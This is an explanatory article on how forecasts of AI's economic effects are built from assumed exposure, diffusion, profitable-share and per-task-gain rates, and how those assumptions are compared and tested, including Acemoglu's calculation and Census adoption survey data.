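# How forecasts of AI capability and adoption are built from assumed substitution, uptake and utilisation rates, and how those assumptions are tested

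## How a forecast is built from assumed rates

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how capable AI systems will become, how widely people and firms will use them, and how that use will affect output, wages and jobs. University economists, banks, international bodies, research groups and AI companies all publish them. Most start from a few assumed rates, such as the share of today's work that AI could do, the share of that work people will use it for, and the time or money it saves each time. An equation or a simulation then turns those rates into a figure for some future year.

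Estimates of what AI will add to yearly economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen. The lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points. The highest is 30, from GATE, a model of the world economy by researchers at the institute Epoch AI. Part of this gap comes from mixing measures. Some entries refer to gross domestic product (GDP), others to output per worker, and others to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The two largest entries, 18 and 30 per cent, are growth rates that a simulated economy reaches, not additions to normal growth. Even for output per worker alone, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), cites projections from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.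 This section describes the method that the adoption-based estimates share, and the section on exposure examines those estimates in detail.

### Data, parameters and structure

A forecast has three parts: data, parameters and structure. The data are observations, such as wages by occupation or a survey of how many firms use AI. The parameters are the numbers the model needs as input, whether someone measured them, borrowed them from another study or guessed them. The structure is the equation or equations that combine the data and parameters.

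*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute of the AI developer Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030 using parameters from different kinds of sources. Labour's share of income is set at 60 per cent, the conventional figure for the United States. The number for how easily one task can replace another comes from earlier work, which traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. The share of work that AI can affect in 2030 is an assumption, guided by ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The equations treat all three the same way, and a reader cannot tell from the final figure which of them were measured.

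A forecast also depends on the model's structure, which is a less visible choice than its parameter values. In Korinek and colleagues' model, research makes workers more productive but does not itself automate further tasks. They point out that the model therefore cannot generate the runaway growth that some other models produce. GATE ties automation to computing power, and investment in computing power can grow enormously, so very fast growth is possible from the start. Two forecasters using different models could therefore agree on every shared parameter and still make very different forecasts.

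### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

People use the word "forecast" for claims of very different strength. Strictly, a forecast is a statement about what will happen that can later be judged right or wrong. *Anticipating the Future* (Brown and Luttinen, 2025) uses the word only for quantitative estimates that researchers make from past and current data and then check for accuracy.

*Annex VII*, a glossary from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines a projection as a possible future path that, unlike a prediction, depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. A scenario is a coherent set of such assumptions together with the future they describe, and the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* states that it is neither a prediction nor a forecast. By contrast, *Forecasts and projections*, guidance from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, defines a projection as an extension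 of past trends and a forecast as one that also accounts for planned policy changes.

Some entries in Cunningham's list are not forecasts in the strict sense. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally expect 30 per cent average growth in the United States over the next ten years, though the model gives that result with some reasonable parameters. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, the most extreme of which has GDP growing at 15.4 per cent a year by 2030. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* does make a forecast, that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Cunningham's list gives 0.07 per cent a year because an earlier draft of the paper had a ten-year figure of 0.71 per cent.

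A conditional forecast can still be tested by checking both its assumed rates and its result. If the rates came true but the result did not, the forecast's structure was wrong or incomplete. If the rates turned out differently, a wrong result is weak evidence about the structure.

### The product of four rates

The adoption-based estimates mostly use what Bontadini and colleagues call task accounting. The forecaster identifies the tasks AI could help with, works out how much of the wage bill they represent, decides how much of that work will really involve AI, and multiplies by the saving. In the form that Korinek and colleagues use, this comes to

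TFP gain ≈ labour share × exposure × diffusion share × gain per task

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Exposure is the share of work tasks, weighted by pay, that AI could do or speed up. The diffusion share is the fraction of cases in which people use AI for those tasks. If AI can help review contracts, for example, it is the fraction of contracts reviewed with AI's help. The gain per task is how much AI lowers the cost of doing a task once, which Korinek and colleagues express as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means the cost drops by about 36 per cent, or the same resources produce about 57 per cent more.

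Multiplication works because of Hulten's theorem, from Charles Hulten's 1978 paper. If a task takes 1 per cent of all spending and its cost falls by a tenth, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.1 per cent fewer resources. The gain for the whole economy is therefore the sum of the savings on all tasks, each weighted by its share of spending. This sum is a first approximation, because it uses the spending shares from before the change, and a large fall in cost changes those shares.

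Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, sets out the general version, in which industries also buy from one another. Each industry's weight, called its Domar weight, is its sales divided by total final spending. The task version uses the labour share as the weight. Exposure is a share of pay, so multiplying it by 0.6 gives a share of all spending.

In their middle scenario for the start of 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume an exposure of 0.30, a diffusion share of 0.40 and a gain of 0.45. Exposed work makes up 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 of all spending, and AI takes part in 40 per cent of that work, or 0.072 of all spending. Multiplying by the gain gives 0.032, so TFP is about 3 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. This is the gain accumulated by 2030, not a yearly rate. GDP rises more, to 8.3 per cent above its no-AI path in the same scenario, largely because businesses also install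 more buildings, machines and computers.

The exact solution of their equations is 0.029, about a tenth lower, because the equations and the formula make different assumptions about demand. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, show that Hulten's formula implicitly assumes that demand for a task rises by 1 per cent whenever its cost falls by 1 per cent, so spending on it never changes. Korinek and colleagues assume a weaker response. When contract reviews get cheaper, firms order more of them, but not enough to keep spending constant. A larger share of the budget then goes to work that AI has not made cheaper, so further savings on contract review matter less.

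Since the formula is a product, doubling any one factor doubles the result. The result is 0.065 whether exposure rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the diffusion share rises to 0.80 or the gain rises to 0.90. In practice, some factors can rise further than others. The diffusion share cannot exceed 1. Korinek and colleagues cap exposure at 0.624, the share of employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs, so doubling it from 0.30 nearly reaches the cap. The gain per task has no upper limit, but with their weaker demand response, doubling it raises the result to only about 0.053.

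Changes in several factors at once multiply together, as their three scenarios show.

| Scenario for 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | Labour share | Exposure | Diffusion share | Gain per task | Product | TFP above no-AI path, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.032 | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.144 | 13.4% |

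Each factor at most triples between the modest and extreme scenarios, but their product rises twentyfold. The last column also includes a small contribution from faster research. The approximation gets worse as the numbers grow. A product of 0.144 in logs corresponds to a gain of 15.5 per cent, two percentage points above the full model's result.

Other forecasts split the same product into different factors. In Bontadini and colleagues' summary of an OECD study, roughly 30 per cent of tasks are exposed, 20 per cent of those are profitable to automate, and the cost saving is 30 per cent, all spread over ten years. This gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.30 ÷ 10, or 0.18 percentage points a year. In this calculation, the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate replaces the diffusion share, and there is no labour share. Anyone comparing two such estimates has to match the factors before comparing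 the totals.

### Forecasts that simulate a process

Other forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Because progress in one year affects progress in the next, their models advance in small time steps instead of just multiplying fixed rates. At each step, the model calculates new progress from compute (specialised chips, with the data centres and electricity that run them), researchers and the progress made so far, then uses the result as an input to the next step.

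*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how quickly a developer moves between two milestones taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the lower milestone as the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and the upper one as an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of progress between them is research productivity multiplied by the developer's research capacity. Capacity grows with the square root of the compute devoted to research, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Productivity rises with capability, until research at the upper milestone goes ten times as fast as at the lower one for the same compute. If capacity doubles every year, the model gives 18 months to get from the lower milestone to the upper one.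 Without the feedback from capability to research, and with every other setting unchanged, it gives about 30 months.

Errors compound in a simulation because each step starts from the result of the previous one, whereas in the product formula a factor that is 10 per cent too high makes the answer 10 per cent too high in any year. Suppose a forecaster assumes that some measure of AI ability doubles every 12 months when it takes 13.2 months, or 10 per cent longer. After three years the forecast is about 21 per cent too high, and after ten years it is almost 90 per cent too high. The error in timing is smaller, as the measure reaches a thousandfold increase after eleven years instead of ten.

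The problem is worse in models with feedback, because the growth rate is itself an output. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, notes that in the AI Futures Project's model the speed of progress after full coding automation is highly sensitive to how quickly this judgement improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the assumed rate and ceiling of research automation dominate the output of a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested that model.

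Not every capability forecast includes this loop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper models the horizon's growth rate as proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the horizon would otherwise double every year, halving compute growth means it grows fourfold over four years instead of sixteenfold. This result depends on the assumption that AI systems do not improve their own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute.

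### What "substitution" refers to

Both families rely on assumptions about substitution, and the word covers three separate processes.

In market forecasts, substitution means a new product taking the place of an old one, as when people ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. Forecasters track the new product's share of users or sales, usually as an S-curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The curve does not show the effect on jobs, because half of all office workers could switch from a search engine to a chatbot without any employer needing fewer of them.

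In models of production, substitution means AI doing work that people did. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues treat capital, which includes AI, and labour as perfect substitutes within a single performance of a task, so either a machine or a person can review a given contract. But they set the elasticity across tasks at 0.5, which makes the tasks complements, so cheaper contract review raises the value of the work that still needs a person.

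In capability forecasts, substitution means compute replacing researchers. A developer can spend compute on running AI systems that do a researcher's job, or on running the experiments those researchers design. If more and better AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, research can speed up even while the supply of chips grows slowly. If they cannot, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the pessimistic assumption that they cannot, by making experimental compute the only input to its research process, and acknowledges that this is open to dispute. *TasteVal* offers some evidence against that assumption, since an AI with better judgement about experiments makes more progress per unit of experimental compute.

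## Exposure and the profitable share of tasks

The exposure factor in the product formula covers only what is technically possible. A firm may leave an exposed task to its staff because the AI system would cost more than the wages it saves. Some forecasters therefore multiply exposure by the profitable share, the fraction of exposed tasks where using AI costs less than not using it. Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's list, took his profitable share of 23 per cent from a study of computer vision, which interprets images. Later forecasters of generative AI, which produces text, code and images, used the same figure.

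### Scoring exposure

Exposure estimates for the United States usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides each occupation into tasks. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Raters judge whether AI could perform each task. The forecaster averages the ratings within each occupation and weights each occupation by its total pay, so an hour of a lawyer's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's.

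Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, rely on task ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues collected from people and the language model GPT-4 for a 2023 paper. One of the paper's scales has five categories, based on how much of a task AI could complete at high quality: none, less than half, 50 to 90 per cent, 90 to 99 per cent, or all.

The method used to turn these categories into one percentage can double the result. Eloundou and colleagues gave the categories evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for convenience. According to Arnon's Penn Wharton forecast of September 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Acemoglu read these scores as the fraction of each task that AI can do, and counted a task as exposed only if that fraction was more than half. This excluded the middle category,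 which has a score of exactly 0.5 but is defined as tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 per cent of the work. Arnon includes the middle category with a weight of 0.7 and raises the weight of the next one from 0.75 to 0.95.

An occupation might have ten equally paid tasks, where AI can do no part of four, less than half of two, 50 to 90 per cent of another two, 90 to 99 per cent of one, and all of the last. Its exposure is (0.75 + 1) ÷ 10, or 17.5 per cent, with Acemoglu's weights and (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.95 + 1) ÷ 10, or 33.5 per cent, with Arnon's. For the whole US economy, Acemoglu gets about 20 per cent and Arnon 40 per cent from the same set of ratings. Arnon also tried the evenly spaced scores as weights, which gave 38 per cent. When he added the tasks of which AI could do less than half, at a weight of 0.25, exposure rose to 48 per cent.

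Other forecasters rate the tasks themselves. In Cunningham's summaries, Goldman Sachs economists picked 13 of O*NET's 39 broad work activities and assumed that AI could handle them up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Researchers writing for the European Central Bank had GPT-4 rate 16,937 tasks. Svanberg and colleagues made their list by hand, because an older set of machine-learning ratings listed tasks such as analysing market trends as suited to image recognition. They reviewed 1,922 combinations of tasks and work activities and kept 420 that a vision system could plausibly do.

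Estimates of exposure depend as much on the unit measured as on the rater. Svanberg and colleagues found that 36 per cent of jobs in US businesses outside farming include at least one task exposed to computer vision, but these tasks account for only 1.6 per cent of pay. Goldman Sachs reported that two-thirds of jobs were exposed to some degree, and that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. Of the two Goldman Sachs figures, only the quarter is suitable for the product formula, because it measures work rather than jobs.

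Tests of exposure scores against what happened to workers have produced weak results. Svanberg and colleagues repeated an earlier test of how well such scores explained unemployment risk across broad occupation groups from 2010 to 2020. Most earlier scores explained less than 3 per cent of the variation. The best of them explained 10.7 per cent, and the team's own vision measures explained 10.9 per cent. The test covers years before ChatGPT, so it does not assess ratings for generative AI. Arnon found that employment in jobs that generative AI could do entirely was 0.75 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2021. These jobs make up about 1 per cent of employment, and he calls the evidence only suggestive.

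### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* replaces the diffusion share in the product formula with a profitable share. The calculation has three steps. The values below come from Cunningham's summary of the 2024 draft.

Acemoglu starts with the 20 per cent of tasks that are exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of these within ten years. On this assumption, AI affects 4.6 per cent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23).

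AI cuts the cost of labour on each affected task by 27 per cent, an average from the experiments covered in the section on gains per task. Multiplying again gives 0.046 × 0.27 = 0.0124, a saving of about 1.2 per cent of labour costs.

The 27 per cent applies only to wages, but tasks also need offices, computers and machines. The last step therefore multiplies by labour's share of the cost of the affected tasks, 0.57, which gives the draft's figure of 0.71 per cent.

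If the other factors stayed the same, changing either the labour share from 0.57 to 0.53 or the saving from 27 to 25 per cent would produce the published 0.66 per cent. The labour share is the more likely explanation, because economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) who followed Acemoglu's method in 2025 still used a saving of 27 per cent. Either way, the revision changes the forecast by only 0.005 percentage points a year.

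Acemoglu also argues in the draft that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as those with a clear measure of success, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and judgement. Allowing for smaller savings on harder tasks lowers his ten-year estimate to below 0.53 per cent.

He presents 0.66 per cent as an upper limit, but this holds only if the factors behind it are not too low. Arnon's reading of the exposure ratings would by itself double the result. A higher profitable share could raise it further, and that share depends heavily on who builds the AI system and how many firms use it.

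### Where the 23 per cent comes from

Svanberg and colleagues asked which vision tasks a US firm would save money by automating. They estimated what it would cost to build, maintain and run a vision system as accurate as the workers it replaced, and compared that with five years of those workers' pay. If the system was cheaper, they counted the task's pay as pay for work worth automating.

The cost of the system depends on the accuracy the task requires, so the team surveyed people who knew the jobs, with an average of nine responses per task. The team took the main engineering costs from an earlier case study, which put them at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Data, computing and retraining cost extra.

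One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6 per cent of a baker's work, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, at the study's 5 per cent discount rate, the saving is worth about $65,000 today, while the engineering costs about $2.9 million. A firm would need roughly 220 bakers to cover the engineering alone.

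This comparison, made for every vision task and every size of firm, showed that 23 per cent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. Most of the rest was not worth automating because the workers doing any one task were spread across too many firms. The team estimated that even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

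The 23 per cent is a share of pay for vision tasks, calculated for firms that each build their own system to replace the worker on the whole task. It is based on wages from 2022 and cloud computing prices from April 2023. It is an estimate of what was already profitable at those prices, not of how much firms would automate over the following ten years.

Svanberg and colleagues projected future shares in separate simulations. If the cost of a system halved every year, half of the pay for vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026, but if the cost fell by 10 per cent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Any ten-year value taken from the study would have to include an assumption about falling costs, which only raise the share in these simulations.

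They also varied the assumptions behind the 23 per cent. The table below uses their alternatives in Acemoglu's published calculation and keeps his other factors unchanged.

| Assumption in Svanberg and colleagues | Profitable share | TFP gain over ten years in Acemoglu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% | 0.66% |
| AI's work is worth twice the worker's | 30% | 0.9% |
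| Most favourable change to any single cost | 33% | 0.9% |
| Free data and computing, small engineering team | 49% | 1.4% |
| One system does the task for the whole economy | 88% | 2.5% |

The profitable share of tasks depends much more on how many firms use the same system than on any single cost. When one system serves every firm, the engineering cost is spread over all the workers who do the task, and almost any task becomes worth automating. Across the values in this table, changing the profitable share changes Acemoglu's forecast by a factor of almost four.

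About 40 per cent of vision tasks need accuracy above 95 per cent, but the study's cost model had no data from systems that accurate. The team had to extrapolate, and they say the choice of curve can substantially affect the estimates.

### Using the 23 per cent for generative AI

Arnon takes the 23 per cent from the vision study and assumes firms will eventually automate that share of the tasks exposed to generative AI. With his exposure of 40 per cent, this gives 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.092, so AI affects just under 10 per cent of current GDP. He assumes that figure will grow to about 15 per cent over two decades, as costs fall and the more exposed industries expand. He also adds an adoption path based on earlier technologies such as the internet, whereas Acemoglu's formula has no separate term for the speed of adoption.

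The IMF study *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the number. Cunningham lists its three main parameters as 19.9 per cent exposure, 23 per cent adoption and a 27 per cent saving in labour costs. With a labour share of 0.57, these would give a TFP gain of 0.7 per cent, the same as in Acemoglu's draft. The study reports a gain of about 1 per cent, over five years instead of ten, so the difference must come from other inputs. Misch and colleagues compiled many scenarios for 31 countries, used regressions to predict how adoption would vary between them, and allowed for regulation that restricts AI in some occupations. Their later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), puts the gain at about 1.1 per cent.

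The first argument for borrowing the 23 per cent figure is that nothing better was available. Svanberg and colleagues knew of only one earlier forecast that took account of technical feasibility and cost, a McKinsey report that put AI adoption anywhere from 4 to 55 per cent. Researchers also understood the costs of computer vision better than those of newer systems. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article on the same research, argues that vision is similar enough to language models to have similar economic effects. It estimates that 80 per cent of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate, and attributes most of the drop to 23 per cent to the cost of adapting a general system to a particular business.

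That cost applies to language models too, because a general chatbot does not know a company's products, prices or internal rules. Svanberg and colleagues describe a maker of industrial parts that wanted to recognise its own components in customers' photographs. A general model would not have seen those components. A company that wants a language model to answer questions about its parts may also have to pay engineers to connect the model to its records or train it further.

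The counterargument is that the main reason for the low vision figure applies much less to generative AI. A firm pays a fee to use a chatbot, and the developer spreads the cost of building it over all its customers. This is closer to the case with an 88 per cent profitable share than to the 23 per cent case. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vision services would reach that scale soon, because suppliers would have to persuade many separate firms to buy the same system and share their data. They also pointed out that language models transfer between settings much better than vision models do, and that firms often already hold the text needed to adapt them.

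The calculation also multiplies a share of tasks based on replacement by a saving based mostly on assistance, so the result measures neither. The 23 per cent counts tasks where a machine replaces the worker entirely, and Svanberg and colleagues excluded systems that only help. Arnon's saving of 25 per cent comes mostly from studies of workers using AI for help, such as customer service staff with an AI assistant or programmers with a code-completion tool. A firm might profitably give an assistant to workers whose tasks it could never profitably hand over to a machine, so the share of tasks where assistance is profitable could be much larger than 23 per cent.

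Some of the same researchers have since added partial automation to the model. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), each firm chooses how accurate a system to buy. Raising accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost far more than reaching good accuracy, so many firms do best to automate only part of a task and leave the difficult cases to people. In radiology, for instance, the system might separate normal scans from abnormal ones, and the radiologist would diagnose the abnormal ones.

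Although this gives firms more options, Li and colleagues found that only about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating for a single firm. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23 per cent, partly because the newer study counts only the part of each task that depends on sight. The share worth automating again rose sharply when one system could serve the whole economy. A forecaster could therefore revise the 23 per cent up or down, depending on whether firms build their own systems or buy shared ones.

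Shared systems are the more realistic assumption for general office tasks done with generative AI, so 23 per cent is probably too low for those tasks. It may be more accurate for tasks that need a custom system. None of the studies measures how much exposed work falls into each group.

### Comparing the forecasts factor by factor

The table lists the factors that six forecasts use. The entries for Goldman Sachs and the two OECD studies come from Cunningham's summaries, and a dash marks a value that those summaries do not give.

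| Forecast | Exposure | Profitable share or adoption | Saving in labour cost | Labour's share of task cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Up to 25% of work | No reduction: assumes widespread adoption | — | — | Output per worker +1.5 points a year for ten years |
| Acemoglu (2024 draft) | 20% | 23% | 27% | About 0.57 (implied) | TFP +0.71% over ten years |
| OECD (2024), United States | — | — | 30% (all task costs) | — | TFP +0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
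| IMF (2025), Europe | 19.9% | 23%, varied by country and scenario | 27% | — | TFP +1% over five years |
| OECD (2025), United States and United Kingdom | — | Three scenarios | — | — | Output per worker +0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 40% | 23%, rising, with an adoption path | 25%, rising to 40% | — | TFP +1.5% by 2035 |

Some of the results are yearly rates and others are totals, so they need converting before they can be compared. Goldman Sachs forecasts a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16 per cent over ten years. Penn Wharton's forecast, by Arnon, is also 1.5 per cent, but that is the total gain by 2035. It averages about 0.15 points a year and peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, which puts Penn Wharton at the low end with the IMF and Acemoglu.

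Acemoglu forecasts a TFP gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years, while Goldman Sachs forecasts a gain in output per worker of roughly 15 per cent. When firms add capital in step with higher TFP, output per worker rises by roughly the TFP gain divided by the labour share. Acemoglu's figure then becomes about 1.2 per cent, and the Goldman Sachs figure is about twelve times as large.

The profitable share accounts for the largest part of that gap. Goldman Sachs forecasts the period after widespread adoption, so it does not limit exposed tasks to a profitable share, as Acemoglu does with his 23 per cent. This alone makes its forecast 4.3 times larger. Its exposure figure of 25 per cent, compared with Acemoglu's 20 per cent, adds a factor of 1.25. The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from larger gains on each task and any other effects in its forecast. Applying the 23 per cent would lower Goldman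 Sachs's forecast from 1.5 to about 0.35 points a year.

Most of the difference between the Penn Wharton and Acemoglu estimates comes from exposure. Penn Wharton's gain by 2035 is about 2.3 times Acemoglu's published figure, and its exposure is twice as high. Both start with the same profitable share and almost the same cost saving. Penn Wharton's saving grows over time, which raises its result, while its adoption path lowers the result in the early years.

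Misch and colleagues forecast a total gain about one and a half times Acemoglu's, but over five years instead of ten, so their yearly rate is three times as high. Cunningham explains that they chose five years because the method does not capture possible longer-term changes from AI. Misch and colleagues also estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's gains by over 30 per cent if it halved exposure in the tasks, occupations and industries it affects.

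The OECD's 2024 forecast is roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's, and the saving per task explains little of the gap. The OECD assumes a saving of 30 per cent and Acemoglu 27, although the OECD's appears to apply to the whole cost of a task, which would make it about twice as large as his after he scales by labour's share. Exposure, adoption and the structure of the model account for the rest. The OECD's model links industries, so cheaper legal or financial services also reduce costs for the firms that buy them, and it includes a drag from slow-growing industries taking up more of the economy. The OECD calculation in the previous section gives only 0.18 points a year, so reaching the forecast range of 0.25 to 0.6 requires higher factors or the links between industries.

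The OECD's 2025 study extended the method to the other G7 countries. In 2024, AI was estimated to add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the United States. The 2025 estimate for the most exposed countries is 0.4 to 1.3 points. Estimated gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, because their economies have fewer knowledge-intensive services and the OECD assumes that they adopt AI more slowly.

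### Forecasts that share a parameter

Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton all forecast that AI will add between 0.07 and 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. These forecasts are not independent, because all three use 23 per cent as the profitable share of tasks, and Acemoglu and Penn Wharton also use the same exposure ratings. If the true profitable share for generative AI were 46 per cent, Acemoglu's ten-year gain would double to 1.3 per cent, Penn Wharton's would roughly double, and the IMF's would rise in the scenarios that use the number. Averaging the forecasts would not reduce an error in the shared figure, because it would push all three in the same direction.

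High forecasts can share a parameter in the same way. In a 2024 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Cunningham traces this assumption to Goldman Sachs and to a 2023 essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated how such a rise would affect output and inflation but made no new estimate of the rise itself, so listing their study beside Goldman Sachs's forecast adds no evidence that 1.5 points is right.

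A forecast is a separate check on a parameter only if it estimates the parameter independently or does not use it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did both in 2024. They reviewed the evidence for each factor in Acemoglu's formula again and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times his result. They also compared AI with earlier technologies, a method that does not use the profitable share. AI would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the digital wave in the United States around the late 1990s, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This method makes the large assumption that AI will resemble one of these technologies, but an error in the 23 per cent estimate of the profitable share would not affect it.

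A better estimate for generative AI would need data on language tasks. Svanberg and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of these tasks that a general model can do without further training, since firms can automate those tasks without paying for a system of their own.

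## What counts as uptake and how it is measured

Even where AI would save money, the gain depends on how often people use it. The product formula includes this as the diffusion share. Statistical offices, pollsters and companies publish many figures for AI adoption, but almost all of them measure a different ratio.

Suppose a company has 100 employees, and 20 of them spend half their time reviewing contracts. Eight of the 20 use AI for this, each on about one contract in four. In a survey of firms, the company counts as a user. In a survey of workers, 8 per cent of its staff use AI, and in a survey of contract reviewers, 40 per cent of them do. The diffusion share for contract review is 10 per cent (0.40 × 0.25), and AI assists about 1 per cent of the company's working hours.

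In economics, the extensive margin of adoption is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, and the intensive margin is how heavily each adopter uses it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) notes that measuring the intensive margin takes detailed data on individual users, which are hard to get. Most published adoption rates therefore cover only the extensive margin.

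### The Census Bureau's firm survey

The main official figure for AI use by US firms comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks. About 10 per cent responded in the winter of 2025–26, which gave some 117,000 responses. If firms that use AI are more or less likely to respond than others, the measured rate of use is biased, and a large sample does not correct this.

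From September 2023 the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A builder who used a chatbot to write invoices could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI use in any business function. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old question missed AI use in finance, sales and customer service, and that software companies did not know how to answer it.

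| Period | What the question covered | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 9.6% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 3 May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 21.7% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

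The figures for the old question follow from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist that reports a rise of 3.9 percentage points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025. The first and last readings of the new question come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The May figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the July figure from an analysis by the office company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026).

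On the new question alone, uptake rose by 7.3 points in ten and a half months, or about 8 points a year. Joining all six readings gives a rise of 15 points in the year to September 2026, but 7.7 of those points came in the two months when the question changed. At the previous year's pace, uptake would have risen by less than one point in those two months, so the new wording probably accounts for about seven. A forecast that extended the joined line would start from almost twice the true pace.

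### Joining the two series

The safest treatment is to keep the series separate. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) redraws the chart with a gap in November 2025 and labels the two sides as not comparable. The writer Dror Poleg also plots the two wordings separately. A forecaster who needs a longer history has to splice the series by adjusting the old readings to estimate how firms would have answered the new question.

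The first step is to estimate the jump between the old and new series. Extending the old series at its previous pace gives about 10.2 per cent for mid-November 2025, when the new question gave 17.3. The new figure is 1.7 times the extended one, or 7.1 points higher. The forecaster can therefore multiply every old reading by 1.7 or add 7.1 points to it. The September 2024 reading of 5.7 per cent becomes 9.7 per cent with the first method and 12.8 per cent with the second.

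How much uptake appears to have accelerated depends on this choice. With multiplication, the rate rose by about 6.5 points a year before the question changed and about 8 points a year afterwards, whereas with addition the annual rise roughly doubled, from 3.9 points to about 8. Multiplying assumes that the old question always missed the same proportion of AI-using firms. Adding assumes that it missed a constant share of all firms, which would mean that roughly one firm in nine was already using AI in late 2023. That seems high, but the data cannot rule it out.

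Allen's figures by industry show that neither rule works everywhere. Changing the question raised the rate by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, to 1.5 times its old level, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, to 2.6 times its old level. Multiplying the old manufacturing rate of 4.7 per cent by the national ratio of 1.7 gives 8 per cent, but the new question found about 12 per cent. Joining the old and new series for an industry therefore requires an estimate of the jump in that industry. Asking some firms the old question and others the new one in the same fortnight would measure the jump directly.

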